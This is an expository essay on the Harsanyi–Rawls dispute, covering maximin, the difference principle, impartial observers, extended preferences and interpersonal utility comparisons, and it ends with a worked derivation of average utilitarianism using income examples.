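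In another society of two, both people have what they need materially, and an indivisible surplus can pay either for A's lessons in higher mathematics or for B's remedial training. A has exceptional ability and an all-consuming wish to learn. B has a severe mental disability and might at best learn to tie his shoelaces, which would give him some minor satisfaction. Again the difference principle favours B and Harsanyi favours A. He then imagined a big society in which a very expensive treatment could slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but only if some of the most brilliant people went without higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they want it.

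Rawls knew that his principle had implications of this kind, and he defended them with Immanuel Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. He thought that we treat B as a means if we give A the resources because A would benefit more. Harsanyi found this interpretation forced. To treat B merely as a means is to use his body or abilities to serve others, and we don't do that when we deny him a drug to which he had no prior right. If denying him the drug did count as using him, then denying A a vital benefit to give B a trivial one would use A even more. Harsanyi seems right, because Kant's principle limits what we may do to people for the benefit of others but doesn't determine which of two people with a claim to the drug should get it.

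### Whether a chooser can do without probabilities

Harsanyi also argued that Rawls's parties cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to think about them. Suppose someone offers you one of two bets for free. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate doesn't win. It would be irrational to turn down both. If you take the first, you act as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, and if you take the second, at most one half. In the same way, he argued, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one.

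In situations X and Y, let p be the probability of occupying the worse of the two places. The expected utility of X is 1 × p + 9 × (1 − p), or 9 − 8p, and that of Y is 4 whatever p is. Someone who maximises expected utility and chooses Y must therefore think that p is at least 5/8. If we raise the better-off person's utility in X from 9 to 99, maximin still selects Y, but p must now be at least 95/98, or about 0.97. If we raise that utility to 9,999, p must be at least 0.9997. A follower of maximin will still choose Y however high that utility goes, so no probability below 1 can explain all of her choices.

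Harsanyi saw no justification for being so sure of ending up worst off. He therefore reversed the argument about descendants. If the original position had been a real event, everyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who voted to give that person absolute priority. The people with a complaint would include those who had gone without a life-saving drug because of that vote.

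This argument is weakest in its claim that choosers act as if they had probabilities. The theorem behind that claim applies only to people whose preferences satisfy the axioms of rational choice. A follower of maximin breaks one of those axioms, so she need not believe that she will be the worst-off person. In *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, Peres (2021) treats maximin and the principle of indifference as rival ways to choose when probabilities are unknown, although the first guides action and the second guides belief. Peres also reports that many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mixture of balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins, and no single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain both choices. Harsanyi would call these people irrational, but Rawls does not have to agree.

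Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about what a probability is. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) stipulated that the parties may use only probabilities based on established facts or well-supported beliefs about the world. Harsanyi held the subjectivist view that probabilities express a person's degrees of confidence and need no such basis. Rawls acknowledged that his stipulation conflicts with the subjectivist view.

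However, this part of the dispute affects only one of Harsanyi's two justifications. Rawls can deny the principle of indifference, which holds that equal chances are the right response to a lack of evidence. But an observer who uses equal chances to give everyone's interests the same weight makes no claim about evidence. To oppose her, Rawls has to argue that adding up weighted interests is the wrong way to be fair to people, and his later arguments tend toward this claim.

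### Rawls's later reasons

In 1974 Rawls began to separate his maximin standard of fair distribution from the rule for choice under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls 1974), he called the two "very different things" and set out to defend the standard without using the rule. In *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (Rawls 1974), he presented aversion to risk as a consequence of his argument rather than an assumption in it. He also discussed what he called the strains of commitment.

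Rawls's 2001 restatement develops these points. Rawls agreed with Harsanyi that maximin would be irrational as a general decision rule, but said he had never proposed it as one. He also conceded that people had "not unreasonably" read his book as relying on a strong psychological aversion to uncertainty, which would have been a very weak argument. He now divided the reasoning into two comparisons.

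In the first, the parties choose between his two principles together and the principle of average utility. They use maximin as a rule of thumb to consider which losses they could not accept. Rawls no longer put much weight on the lack of probabilities and relied instead on the claims that his principles guarantee everyone a satisfactory position and that average utility might lead to intolerable ones. For example, restricting the religious freedom of a small, weak minority might benefit a large majority enough to raise the average. The parties act as trustees for people whose religion they don't know. In Rawls's view, a trustee who gambled that their client belonged to the majority would fail to understand what religious conviction is.

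The strains of commitment add a further reason. The parties make an agreement, and to do so in good faith they must reasonably expect to be able to keep it. They must accept the principles for life, so they have no second chance to recover a loss, as a gambler might. A person could therefore rationally choose some things that she could not honestly agree to. Harsanyi's observer chooses alone, so she never has to ask whether the worst-off person could willingly uphold the arrangement.

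In the second comparison, liberties and fair opportunities are already secure. The parties choose between the difference principle and a rule that maximises average utility above a guaranteed social minimum. Rawls defended the difference principle here by appealing to reciprocity between citizens and to the benefits of a public standard of justice. He did not use maximin, which he said lends the principle little support. He considered his case in this comparison less conclusive than in the first.

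The priority of liberty is the part of Rawls's theory that conflicts most directly with Harsanyi's decision theory. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to the continuity axiom. If losing one's basic liberties is so bad that no chance of other gains can make up for any risk of it, a rational person would refuse every such gamble and so violate the axiom. Daskal thinks that rejecting continuity is the most natural reply for a follower of Rawls. He argues that this reply might support part of the principle of equal liberties but fails as a defence of the difference principle.

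He also doubts that such sharp breaks in value are common. Someone might say that no relief from a headache could compensate for the ruin of their life's work, and yet take a painkiller that has a minute chance of interfering with it. Rawls's example of religious freedom is harder to treat this way, because the policy he describes would certainly deprive some people of it. But each party to the agreement faces only a chance of being among them, and the continuity axiom allows one to weigh that chance.

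Harsanyi refused to give liberty absolute priority. He believed that economic growth in poor countries often requires concentrating power in the government, and perhaps curtailing civil liberties somewhat. He asked what entitled a moral philosopher to tell these countries that no gain in development could justify even a small loss of liberty. Rawls allowed restrictions where social conditions make it impossible to establish the basic liberties effectively, but only as far as the restrictions help to bring about conditions in which people can have those liberties. The two therefore disagree about countries that could secure these liberties now but would grow richer by limiting some of them.

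### Whether the counterexamples reach the basic structure

In 1974 Rawls answered Harsanyi's examples of the antibiotic and the mathematics lessons by restricting the scope of his principle. He wrote that it was not meant for a doctor's treatment of patients or a university's treatment of students, because "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". In a postscript to his own paper, Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He replaced the two patients with a whole country that must decide whether scarce doctors should first treat the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, where each group might include hundreds of thousands of people. The mathematics example can be enlarged in the same way. Harsanyi asked at what number of people the basic principles of morality were supposed to change.

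This answer is inadequate because Rawls's restriction is mainly about what the principle compares, not about numbers. The difference principle ranks basic institutions by the lifetime prospects they give the least advantaged. Rawls measured these prospects in "primary goods", such as income and wealth, that people need as citizens, and he assumed citizens are normal, fully cooperating members of society. A rich man with terminal cancer is not among the least advantaged in this sense. The principle therefore doesn't require a health service to treat the most hopelessly ill first, whether it has two patients or two million. Nor does it require a society to spend its surplus on teaching someone to tie his shoelaces, since this would hardly change anyone's income or opportunities.

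The restriction keeps the difference principle from implying these verdicts by leaving the cases undecided. We still need to know how a country should distribute medical care and what it owes to people with severe disabilities, and the principle by itself doesn't answer either question. Harsanyi's theory does, although many people would dislike what it implies for the disabled person in his example.

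Other objections do apply to the basic structure. Rawls considered a case in which an extra billion dollars for the better-off might be just or unjust depending on whether the worst-off gained or lost a penny. He replied that such cases would not arise because, in a competitive economy with equal liberties and open opportunities, the better-off can gain only in ways that also help the worst-off, and large inequalities tend to shrink. Utilitarians similarly reply that slavery would never in fact maximise happiness. Rawls accepted that both theories depend on general facts about society, but he thought it unwise to let people's liberties depend on uncertain calculations. Harsanyi held that basic principles must be exactly right, not just approximately right. By that standard, the billion-dollar case counts against the difference principle even if it never arises.

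Harsanyi's example of saving for the future rests on plausible assumptions. Technological progress will probably make later generations richer than ours even if we add nothing to what we inherited. Any net saving would then transfer resources from poorer people to richer ones, and the difference principle would forbid it. According to Harsanyi, Rawls saw this and avoided it by abandoning the principle for this problem and assuming that the parties care about their descendants. This example is more damaging than the antibiotic one because saving is a matter for the basic structure of every society. A defender has to limit the difference principle again, to people who live at the same time. Harsanyi admitted that utilitarianism had trouble here too, since the usual calculations seemed to require a generation to save more than half its income. He thought that more realistic estimates of how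 much later generations would benefit from the wealth solved the problem.

On ordinary questions of distribution, the two theories are closer than the examples suggest. Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful approximation for studying taxes, because it requires less detailed comparisons of people's utilities. If maximin gave a top tax rate of 50 per cent, he expected the utilitarian rate to be a little lower. Rawls thought that people in the original position might be so averse to risk that choosing policies by the average of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities would give nearly the same economic policies as the difference principle.

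The counterexamples therefore defeat maximin as a general rule of choice, which Rawls did not defend, and the difference principle as a general rule for distributing benefits. They are much weaker against the restricted principle. But they still damage the argument Harsanyi was attacking, because if rationality does not require maximin, the difference principle needs some other support, as Rawls agreed by 2001.

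### Two ideals of fairness

Many commentators have sided with Harsanyi because they take the dispute to be about which decision rule is rational in Rawls's original position. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi reached different conclusions because they set out to model different moral ideals. He considers the question of the decision rule secondary and thinks neither side won. One summary of the paper lists Rawls's ideals as autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and Harsanyi's as impersonality. On this reading, allowing or forbidding probabilities is itself a moral choice.

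The diagnosis fits Rawls's later work well. Rawls was willing to describe his parties as maximising a utility function, provided that it reflected the needs of free and equal citizens instead of people's actual preferences. He thought any conception of justice could be expressed in this form, so the form could not be what divided him from utilitarians. The diagnosis fits Harsanyi less well, because he believed that the axioms of rationality left no acceptable alternative to expected utility. But the axioms don't require the observer to consider each person's place equally likely, and one of Harsanyi's two reasons why she should was openly moral.

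Giving the observer an equal chance of being Ann or Bob makes the ranking of X and Y impartial in the sense that it stays the same if they trade places, so that X gives her 1 and him 9. The capitalist's personal preference fails this test, since he would favour socialism if he expected to do better under it. But maximin passes, because the lowest utility in X is 1 whoever has it, and so does multiplying the two utilities. This kind of impartiality is therefore not enough to rank X above Y.

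The equal-chance observer prefers X because Ann's gain of 5 outweighs Bob's loss of 3, just as one person might accept a worse result in one possible future for a better one in another. Whether gains and losses to different people can be treated this way is a separate dispute. Rawls's parties would ask whether Bob could willingly uphold an arrangement that leaves him with 1 when he could have had 4. Neither procedure depends on names or positions, and a person can adopt either without making a mistake about probability. To get from impartiality to the average, Harsanyi needs the further moral premise that being fair to everyone means choosing as one would for oneself with an equal chance of living each life.

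## Judging other lives by the tastes of those who live them

An observer with an equal chance of living each life has to know how good each life would be, and some of them will include things she can't stand. In the 1977 essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi gave the example of judging a devoted fish eater's meals by one's own intense dislike of seafood. Suppose a plan would give fish every day to villagers who love it. If the observer hates fish and imagines eating those meals with her own tastes, she will count the plan as a misfortune for the villagers. An equal chance of being each of them doesn't correct this, because she still judges every life by her own tastes.

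Harsanyi therefore required her to adopt each person's tastes along with their circumstances. Under this rule, the acceptance principle, she prefers being Ann in situation x to being Ann in situation y if and only if Ann prefers x to y. Mongin notes that logic doesn't force this on her, since she could understand Ann's tastes perfectly and still rank Ann's possible lives by her own. The principle is a moral stipulation, and it does the same work here as the Pareto condition does in the aggregation theorem. (Harsanyi applied it to informed preferences, and he excluded some preferences on moral grounds.)

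The acceptance principle covers only comparisons between different lives for the same person. The observer must also compare being Ann in one situation with being Bob in another, each with their own tastes. Such a preference is called an extended preference. Mongin discusses an example from Amartya Sen, in which a devout Muslim eats pork and a devout Hindu eats beef. Each would prefer not to, and under the acceptance principle the observer must agree with them both. But the principle doesn't determine whether it is worse to be the Muslim who has eaten pork or the Hindu who has eaten beef.

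Judging each life by the tastes of the person living it also leaves open whose attitude to risk the observer should use. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (2010) distinguishes "accidents of birth", which the observer faces as herself, from "life chances", which she faces as the person she imagines becoming. If Ann is cautious, the observer should be cautious about the risks in Ann's career. But nobody in society gambles on whom to be, so the observer's attitude to that gamble has to be her own. Harsanyi treated the two kinds of risk as interchangeable, which requires the observer to ignore differences between people's attitudes to risk. If she keeps them separate, similar axioms lead to a broader family of rules, which may transform each person's utility before averaging.

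### One taste for everyone

Vickrey's version avoids most of these difficulties. His observer doesn't know which income she will have, but she keeps her own preferences, which Vickrey in effect assumed everyone shares. The same utility scale then applies to each income, whoever receives it, so there is no need to convert between different people's units. The averaging formula follows so directly that Mongin calls the result trivial.

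However, the argument then applies only to people who are all alike. On Ann's scale from earlier, yearly incomes of $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000 have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1. In one society everyone earns $30,000, and in another half the people earn $10,000 and half earn $50,000. Ann expects a utility of 0.75 from the equal society and 0.5 from the unequal one, so she prefers the equal one. Someone more willing to take risks, for whom $30,000 has a utility of only 0.4, expects 0.4 and 0.5, so he prefers the unequal one. Both assume they have an equal chance of being in each person's position, and neither makes a mistake. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik raised this problem in 1968, and Mongin agrees that people's attitudes to risk vary and that there seems to be no reason why they shouldn't.

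Income also leaves out much of what makes a life go well. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, imagines a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic who must go together to either a cricket match or a baseball game. The observer can't judge how each fan would fare from even a full description of the two outings, unless it includes the fans' tastes.

Mongin also objects that an observer who keeps her own tastes still judges from her own point of view, so it is doubtful that her choice is a moral judgement. Vickrey's assumption hides this problem, because when everyone has the same tastes it makes no difference whose tastes she uses.

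### Empathy and the similarity postulate

Harsanyi thought that people compare each other's utilities all the time. A family with one nut left at the end of a trip may have to decide who needs food most. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will ask which friend would enjoy it most. We make these comparisons by what Harsanyi called imaginative empathy, imagining that we have the other person's position, taste, education, social background, values and psychological make-up, and asking how much satisfaction we would then get. His theory assumes only that we sometimes have to make such comparisons, not that we make them well. If the family refused to make one on philosophical grounds, they would all go hungry.

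Empathy can work only if people are fundamentally alike. Harsanyi therefore assumed that, after allowing for differences such as taste and education, your basic psychological reactions to a situation would be much the same as mine. He called this the similarity postulate. No observation can test it directly, because I can't observe your feelings. But Harsanyi pointed out that we rely on the same postulate when we believe that other people have feelings at all. A world in which everyone else was an unfeeling robot would look exactly like ours, and we reject that possibility because other people are so much like us. He therefore thought it illogical to accept that others enjoy a good dinner but refuse to assume that they enjoy it about as much as we do, after allowing for differences in taste, bodily needs and health.

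The robot argument supports rough comparisons well. It would be arbitrary to suppose, without evidence, that Ann feels everything a thousand times more strongly than Bob. But an average requires a definite rate of exchange between Ann's gains and Bob's, and it is unclear how much to allow for their differences. Suppose Bob shrugs at a dinner that delights Ann. If he merely cares less about food, this affects how we should count his meals. If he has a calmer temperament, perhaps we should count all his gains for less. The similarity postulate doesn't settle which explanation is right.

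Harsanyi also had a more ambitious account, which he set out in his 1977 book and again in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008), a dictionary entry that appeared in a new edition after his death. Let A stand for a person's position, meaning the resources available to them, and let R stand for the psychological characteristics that result from their genes, education and life experience. Their utility is then

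U = V(A, R)

where V represents the laws of psychology. Because R already includes everything that makes one person's utility function differ from another's, V must be the same for all of us. Anyone with your biology and history would have your utility function. On this account, whether Ann or Bob would gain more from a concert is a question of fact, and someone who knew V could calculate the answer.

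Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about V. We have to use our own estimates of it, and he expected these to go wrong most often for people whose cultural and social background differs from ours. As an example of a comparison we might be unable to make, he described a group of people who claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric form of abstract art, which doesn't appeal to him at all despite his best efforts. He may have no way to find out whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought few moral or political decisions depend on comparisons this hard.

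### Why a shared psychology does not give shared preferences

In the 1977 book, Harsanyi concluded from the common function V that all observers would have the same extended preferences. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) argues that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about.

A simplified version of one of his examples shows the mistake. Suppose your taste for comfort over excitement grows as you get older. At 25 you give comfort a weight of 0.25 and excitement a weight of 0.75, and at 75 the weights are the other way round. A life with 2 units of comfort and 1 of excitement then scores 1.25 at age 25 and 1.75 at age 75. The higher score at 75 doesn't show that you prefer being old, because other numbers describe your preferences just as well. If we multiply all your scores at 25 by 4 and all your scores at 75 by 4/3, each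 age still ranks every mixture of comfort and excitement in the same order, but the same life now scores 5 at age 25 and about 2.3 at age 75. Age causes your preferences in this example, but neither set of numbers shows whether you have a preference about age itself.

Harsanyi's V has the same structure, with psychological characteristics in place of age. It contains one preference ranking for each set of characteristics, such as Ann's or Bob's, but no comparison between a life with one set and a life with another.

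Broome also gives a case in which extended preferences seem to differ. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's characteristics, because an academic has a slight chance of contributing to knowledge. He knows that as a financial adviser he would not value knowledge as he does now, but his present values shape his preference between the two lives. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Mongin adapts a fable by La Fontaine to make the same point. A rich, worried banker might prefer to be a poor, light-hearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would prefer to be the banker, even if both understand perfectly what each life is like.

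Mongin adds that if all observers knew the laws of psychology, they would at most agree in predicting how far the shoemaker's life satisfies the shoemaker and the banker's life satisfies the banker. But an observer can predict that a life would satisfy the person living it without preferring that life for himself.

Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi's book. If I took on every characteristic of the financial adviser, nothing of my own personality would be left. That life would therefore be exactly as good for me as it is for the adviser, and the same goes for anyone else who imagines taking it on. So if people prefer what is better for them, everyone must have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts everything except the last step. He argues that even rational and well-informed people can disagree about such lives, because a life contains different kinds of goods, such as knowledge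 and luxury, and no objective scale fully ranks amounts of one against amounts of the other.

In a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, Broome turns this into a dilemma for anyone who wants to base comparisons on preferences alone. If there is no truth about which of two lives is better, ideally informed people may still disagree. If there is a truth, their preferences may all agree, but only because they follow a standard of goodness that doesn't come from preferences. He thinks Harsanyi relied on such a standard himself. To compare his own benefit from a new car with a friend's benefit from a new sailboat, Harsanyi asked how much he would gain from the boat if he had taken up sailing and had his friend's skill. In asking this, he assumed that the gain has a definite size before he forms a preference about it.

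The objection defeats the claim that all observers must have the same extended preferences, but it doesn't show that lives can't be compared. Broome has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being. Mongin thinks that all observers might plausibly make the same comparisons if they compared well-being directly. But Harsanyi's argument would then need a separate defence of the measure of well-being, and of using its expected value, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction starts from preferences.

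### How one person's unit can reverse a ranking

In the example from earlier sections, Ann has a utility of 9 and Bob has 1 in situation X, and each has 4 in situation Y. Comparing these numbers requires a common unit, but Bob's choices would fit just as well if his utilities were doubled.

| Situation | Ann | Bob | Mean | Bob, doubled | Mean with Bob doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5.5 |
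| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

X is better with the original numbers, but Y is better if we double Bob's. Ann loses 5 and Bob gains 3 when we move from X to Y, so multiplying Bob's numbers by any factor above 5/3 reverses the ranking. Hammond shows that if we shrink everyone else's units far enough, the remaining person becomes a dictator, whose preferences settle any choice from a given finite set of situations.

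Suppose two observers, Carla and Dev, both meet all of Harsanyi's requirements. They satisfy the expected-utility axioms, give themselves an equal chance of being Ann or Bob, and accept Ann's and Bob's own preferences. Carla's extended preferences match the original numbers, and Dev's match the doubled ones. Carla therefore ranks X above Y, and Dev ranks Y above X.

Mongin describes this situation in his "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. From Harsanyi's axioms, he derives only that each observer ranks societies by an average of utilities whose scales depend on that observer. To get a single formula for everyone, he must also assume that all observers share the same extended preferences. He says Harsanyi's formal presentation may give the impression that the other axioms are enough.

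Mongin also lets observers choose their own probabilities of being each person. Suppose a third observer uses Carla's numbers but thinks she has a 1/3 chance of being Ann and a 2/3 chance of being Bob. She expects 9/3 + 2/3, or about 3.7, from X and 4 from Y, so she agrees with Dev. Doubling Bob's utilities has the same effect on the ranking as making the observer twice as likely to be Bob as Ann.

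To separate these two influences, Mongin compares two sets of an observer's preferences. In the first, she chooses among lotteries that state her chances of being each person, and these choices fix the relative sizes of people's units of utility. In the second, she ranks social situations without any stated chances, and her ranking reveals the probabilities she has in mind. Each person then has a definite weight in each observer's ranking, but the weights are typically unequal and differ between observers.

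A follower of Harsanyi can reject the unequal probabilities by citing the moral reason for equal chances. But that reason doesn't help settle the disagreement between Carla and Dev, who already use equal chances.

### Setting the unit by empathy

An observer who trusts her empathy can relate two people's utility scales with two judgements. Suppose Carla judges that Ann and Bob are equally well off in Y, and that Ann in X is as well off as Bob would be in a third situation, Z. If she gives Ann 4 in Y and 9 in X, she must give Bob 4 in Y and 9 in Z, and Bob's choices among gambles determine the rest of his scale. Harsanyi uses a similar argument to show that anyone who accepts cardinal utility and can compare people's levels of utility can also compare their gains and losses.

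The method assumes the similarity postulate and an observer with a good deal of skill. If she predicts that a fish eater would gladly swap his fish for meat, and he refuses, it is easy to see that she has misread his tastes. A mistake about his unit of utility is much harder to find, because it leads to no false prediction about what he would choose for himself. The only sign of it may be that another careful observer reaches a different answer, and even that doesn't show which of them is wrong.

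### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism sets the unit of utility without relying on empathy. It assigns 1 to each person's best outcome and 0 to their worst, and society ranks options by the sum of these scaled utilities. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.

They measure how strongly someone prefers one prospect to another in terms of chances of that person's best outcome. Suppose Ann finds P as good as a 70 per cent chance of her best outcome, with her worst otherwise, and Q as good as a 40 per cent chance. The strength of her preference for P over Q is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If Bob prefers Q to P with a strength of 0.3 and everyone else is indifferent, the new axiom requires society to be indifferent between P and Q.

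The stronger form of Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum with positive weights. The proof also assumes that for each person there are two prospects between which only that person has a preference. By mixing such prospects, one can always construct a case in which Ann and Bob have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Society is then indifferent too, so Ann's weight times her gain equals Bob's weight times his loss. Since the gain and the loss are the same size, the weights must be equal, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair of people. Karni and Weymark thus obtain equal weights from one fixed set of preferences, which Mongin had thought impossible.

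The common unit, however, comes from their measure of strength, not from the proof. They acknowledge that it is an ethical choice to treat people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do, and cite Robbins, who held in 1938 that a postulate of equal capacity rests on ethical principle, not scientific demonstration. They also accept that there are other ways to measure strength of preference.

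This choice is hard to defend when people have very different things at stake. Suppose the available options differ in whether Ann gets a life-saving operation and in the colour of Bob's street lamps. If Bob has even a faint preference about the colour, his best and worst outcomes are as far apart on the scale as Ann's.

The method also makes the ranking of two options depend on which other options are listed. If X and Y are the only options, Ann has 1 in X and 0 in Y, Bob has 0 in X and 1 in Y, and the result is a tie. Suppose we add an option that gives Ann 0 and Bob 2 on the original scale. Both prefer Y to this option, but it lowers Ann's worst outcome from 4 to 0, so Y rises to 4/9 on her new scale and beats X by about 1.44 to 1. If the added option instead gives Ann 4 and Bob 0 on the original scale, Bob's worst outcome becomes 0, his utility in X rises to 0.25, and X beats Y by 1.25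 to 1. A defender can avoid such reversals by using one comprehensive list of outcomes for every decision, but then has to justify what is on the list.

### Extended preferences without a single shared ranking

Another approach is to keep extended preferences and try to deal with the disagreement between observers. Hammond suggests letting the observer choose her chances of being each person. If she would give up two chances of moving Bob from X to Y for one chance of moving Ann from Y to X, we can infer how she weighs Bob's gain against Ann's. This method fixes the units for one observer, provided she has such preferences, but Carla and Dev would make different trades.

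The economist Ken Binmore argues that these differences will disappear in the long run, because people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations. In his chapter in the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Broome points out that, under Binmore's mathematics, the comparisons people eventually share assign stronger preferences to those with more bargaining power. If the powerful and the weak both prefer sunshine to rain, society will count sunshine as a greater gain for the powerful. A utilitarian distribution would then give most of the goods to the people who would have won them in a free-for-all. Such agreement would fix a common unit but give us no moral reason to use it.

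Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, thinks the trouble begins earlier, with the attempt to imagine being someone else. He describes Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, who must compare a life of Cleopatra with a life of Shakespeare. Plausibly, nobody born in 1980 could have been born in the first century BC, so Harsanyi's method asks her for a preference between two impossible states of affairs. To avoid such puzzles, Mongin reads Harsanyi as asking the observer to remain herself but imagine being subject to whatever causes the other person's preferences. Adler replies that this leaves out too much, because a mild health problem might make someone's life worse without affecting what they prefer, and the observer would have to ignore it.

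He adds that people can have extended preferences for the wrong reasons. Sue might prefer the life of a poor, honest clerk to that of a rich swindler because she disapproves of swindling, even if she thinks the swindler is better off. Her preference would then be a poor guide to which of them is better off.

Adler's solution is to replace empathy with sympathy, by which he means care and concern for another person. Sue considers which outcomes she would prefer if she cared about Cleopatra, and combines this with her judgements about well-being. She doesn't have to imagine being Cleopatra. Adler expects sympathetic observers to disagree, and he bases comparisons on the views of many of them. His ranking doesn't have to be complete, so it may leave some pairs of lives unranked.

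This method assumes that sympathy is a reliable guide to well-being and that there is an acceptable way to combine different observers' views. *Aggregating extended preferences* presents a problem for combining them, related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, and recommends giving up Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Whether Ann's life counts as better than Bob's could then depend on what observers think of some third life. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend extended preferences against the charge that they make no sense, but conclude that they are not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being.

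Harsanyi's averaging rule could still rank some policies if observers only partly agreed about units. Suppose all reasonable observers place Bob's unit somewhere between Carla's value and Dev's, which is twice as large. They can't agree on whether X or Y is better, because the ranking changes when Bob's unit is worth 5/3 of Carla's value. But suppose another policy would reduce Ann from 9 to 8 and raise Bob from 1 to 4. Ann loses 1, and Bob gains 3 on Carla's scale and 6 on Dev's, so the policy raises the average on both scales and every scale in between.

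## Averaging the utilities, with a worked example

The mean of the utilities follows in a few steps if we assume that the observer has an equal chance of being in each person's place, takes on that person's tastes and can compare different people's gains. The steps rely on different premises, so someone who dislikes the conclusion can see which premise to reject.

### The derivation

Write Ui(x) for person i's utility in situation x, on that person's own scale, and Vi(x) for the observer's utility for being person i in x. The first line connects the two:

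(1) Vi(x) = ai × Ui(x) + bi, where ai is positive

The observer's numbers for a person's possible lives are that person's own numbers with a different unit (ai) and a different starting point (bi). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show this by locating the two ends of the person's scale on the observer's scale. Suppose Ann gives 0 to her worst outcome and 1 to her best, while the observer gives 2 to being Ann at her worst and 10 to being Ann at her best. Ann finds a teaching job exactly as good as a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of her worst, so the job has a utility of 0.75 for her. By the acceptance principle, an observer who is sure to be Ann is also indifferent between the job and the gamble. By the expected-utility axioms, being Ann in that job is then worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 to the observer. The same calculation works for all of Ann's outcomes,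 with ai = 8 and bi = 2.

This line needs the acceptance principle to cover prospects as well as settled situations, but in Mongin's formal statement it covers only settled situations. Under that version, the observer must rank Ann's possible lives as Ann does. If Ann's utilities are all positive, their squares give the same ranking, so the observer could use the squares and end up averaging those instead of the utilities.

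The second line comes from the equal-chance assumption:

(2) The observer ranks x as she ranks the prospect of being each of the n people in x with probability 1/n.

Nothing has been averaged yet. A follower of maximin could accept this line and judge the prospect by its worst place. The averaging comes from applying the expected-utility axioms to the observer's own choice:

(3) W(x) = [V1(x) + ... + Vn(x)]/n

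Substituting line 1 into line 3 gives

(4) W(x) = [a1U1(x) + ... + anUn(x)]/n + [b1 + ... + bn]/n

The second term is the same in every situation, so it can't affect the ranking of two situations with the same members. The first is a weighted mean. To turn it into the plain mean, all the ai must be equal:

(5) W(x) = [U1(x) + ... + Un(x)]/n

Here the argument needs a common unit for Ann's and Bob's utilities. As with the aggregation theorem, choosing new units can always make the weights equal, but the utilities in line 5 then already contain this observer's judgement of how Bob's gains compare with Ann's. She has to reach that judgement by empathy or some other method. She doesn't have to match their starting points, because the bi have dropped out, so for a fixed group of people she only needs to compare gains and losses.

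In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi recommended the same test for choosing between moral standards. He admitted that the answer may be very hard to work out, but thought we would at least know what problem we are trying to solve.

### Three people and two distributions of income

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal each have a utility equal to the square root of their yearly income in thousands of dollars, and that one unit of utility means the same for all three. Arrangement P gives them unequal incomes, and arrangement Q gives them equal incomes.

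| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in P | 100 | 36 | 4 | 140 | 46.7 |
| Utility in P | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| Income in Q | 36 | 36 | 36 | 108 | 36 |
| Utility in Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The rule ranks P and Q equally, although P has $32,000 more income in total. In Q the observer is sure of $36,000. In P she has one chance in three of that same income, and otherwise an even chance of $100,000 or $4,000. That even chance is as good to her as a certain $36,000, because half of 10 plus half of 2 is 6, the utility of $36,000. Her average income in P would be about $46,700, so she is willing to give up more than $10,000 of it to avoid the risk.

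The move from P to Q can also be described as a tax. The government takes $64,000 from Ann, but only $32,000 reaches Cal. The rest is lost, perhaps to administration or because people work less. Ann loses 4 units of utility and Cal gains 4, so the mean stays the same. If $45,000 reached Cal, his income would be $49,000 and his utility 7, and the mean would rise to 6.33. If only $21,000 reached him, his utility would be 5 and the mean would fall to 5.67. Under the rule, this transfer is therefore acceptable only if no more than half the money is lost.

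With no waste, the best policy would divide the $140,000 equally, giving a mean utility of about 6.8. In P, another $1,000 would add about 0.24 to Cal's utility and 0.05 to Ann's, so moving money from her to him raises the mean until their incomes are equal.

In their introduction, Sen and Williams object to how much information a utilitarian total leaves out. Once the utilities have been added up, we no longer know who has what, and people matter no more as individuals than separate petrol tanks do in a study of national fuel consumption. Averaging doesn't restore that information. Harsanyi could reply that Cal's poverty has already affected the result, because it makes another $1,000 count about five times as much for him as for Ann. That answers the charge that the rule ignores people's circumstances, but once the utilities are fixed, the average is still the same no matter who has them.

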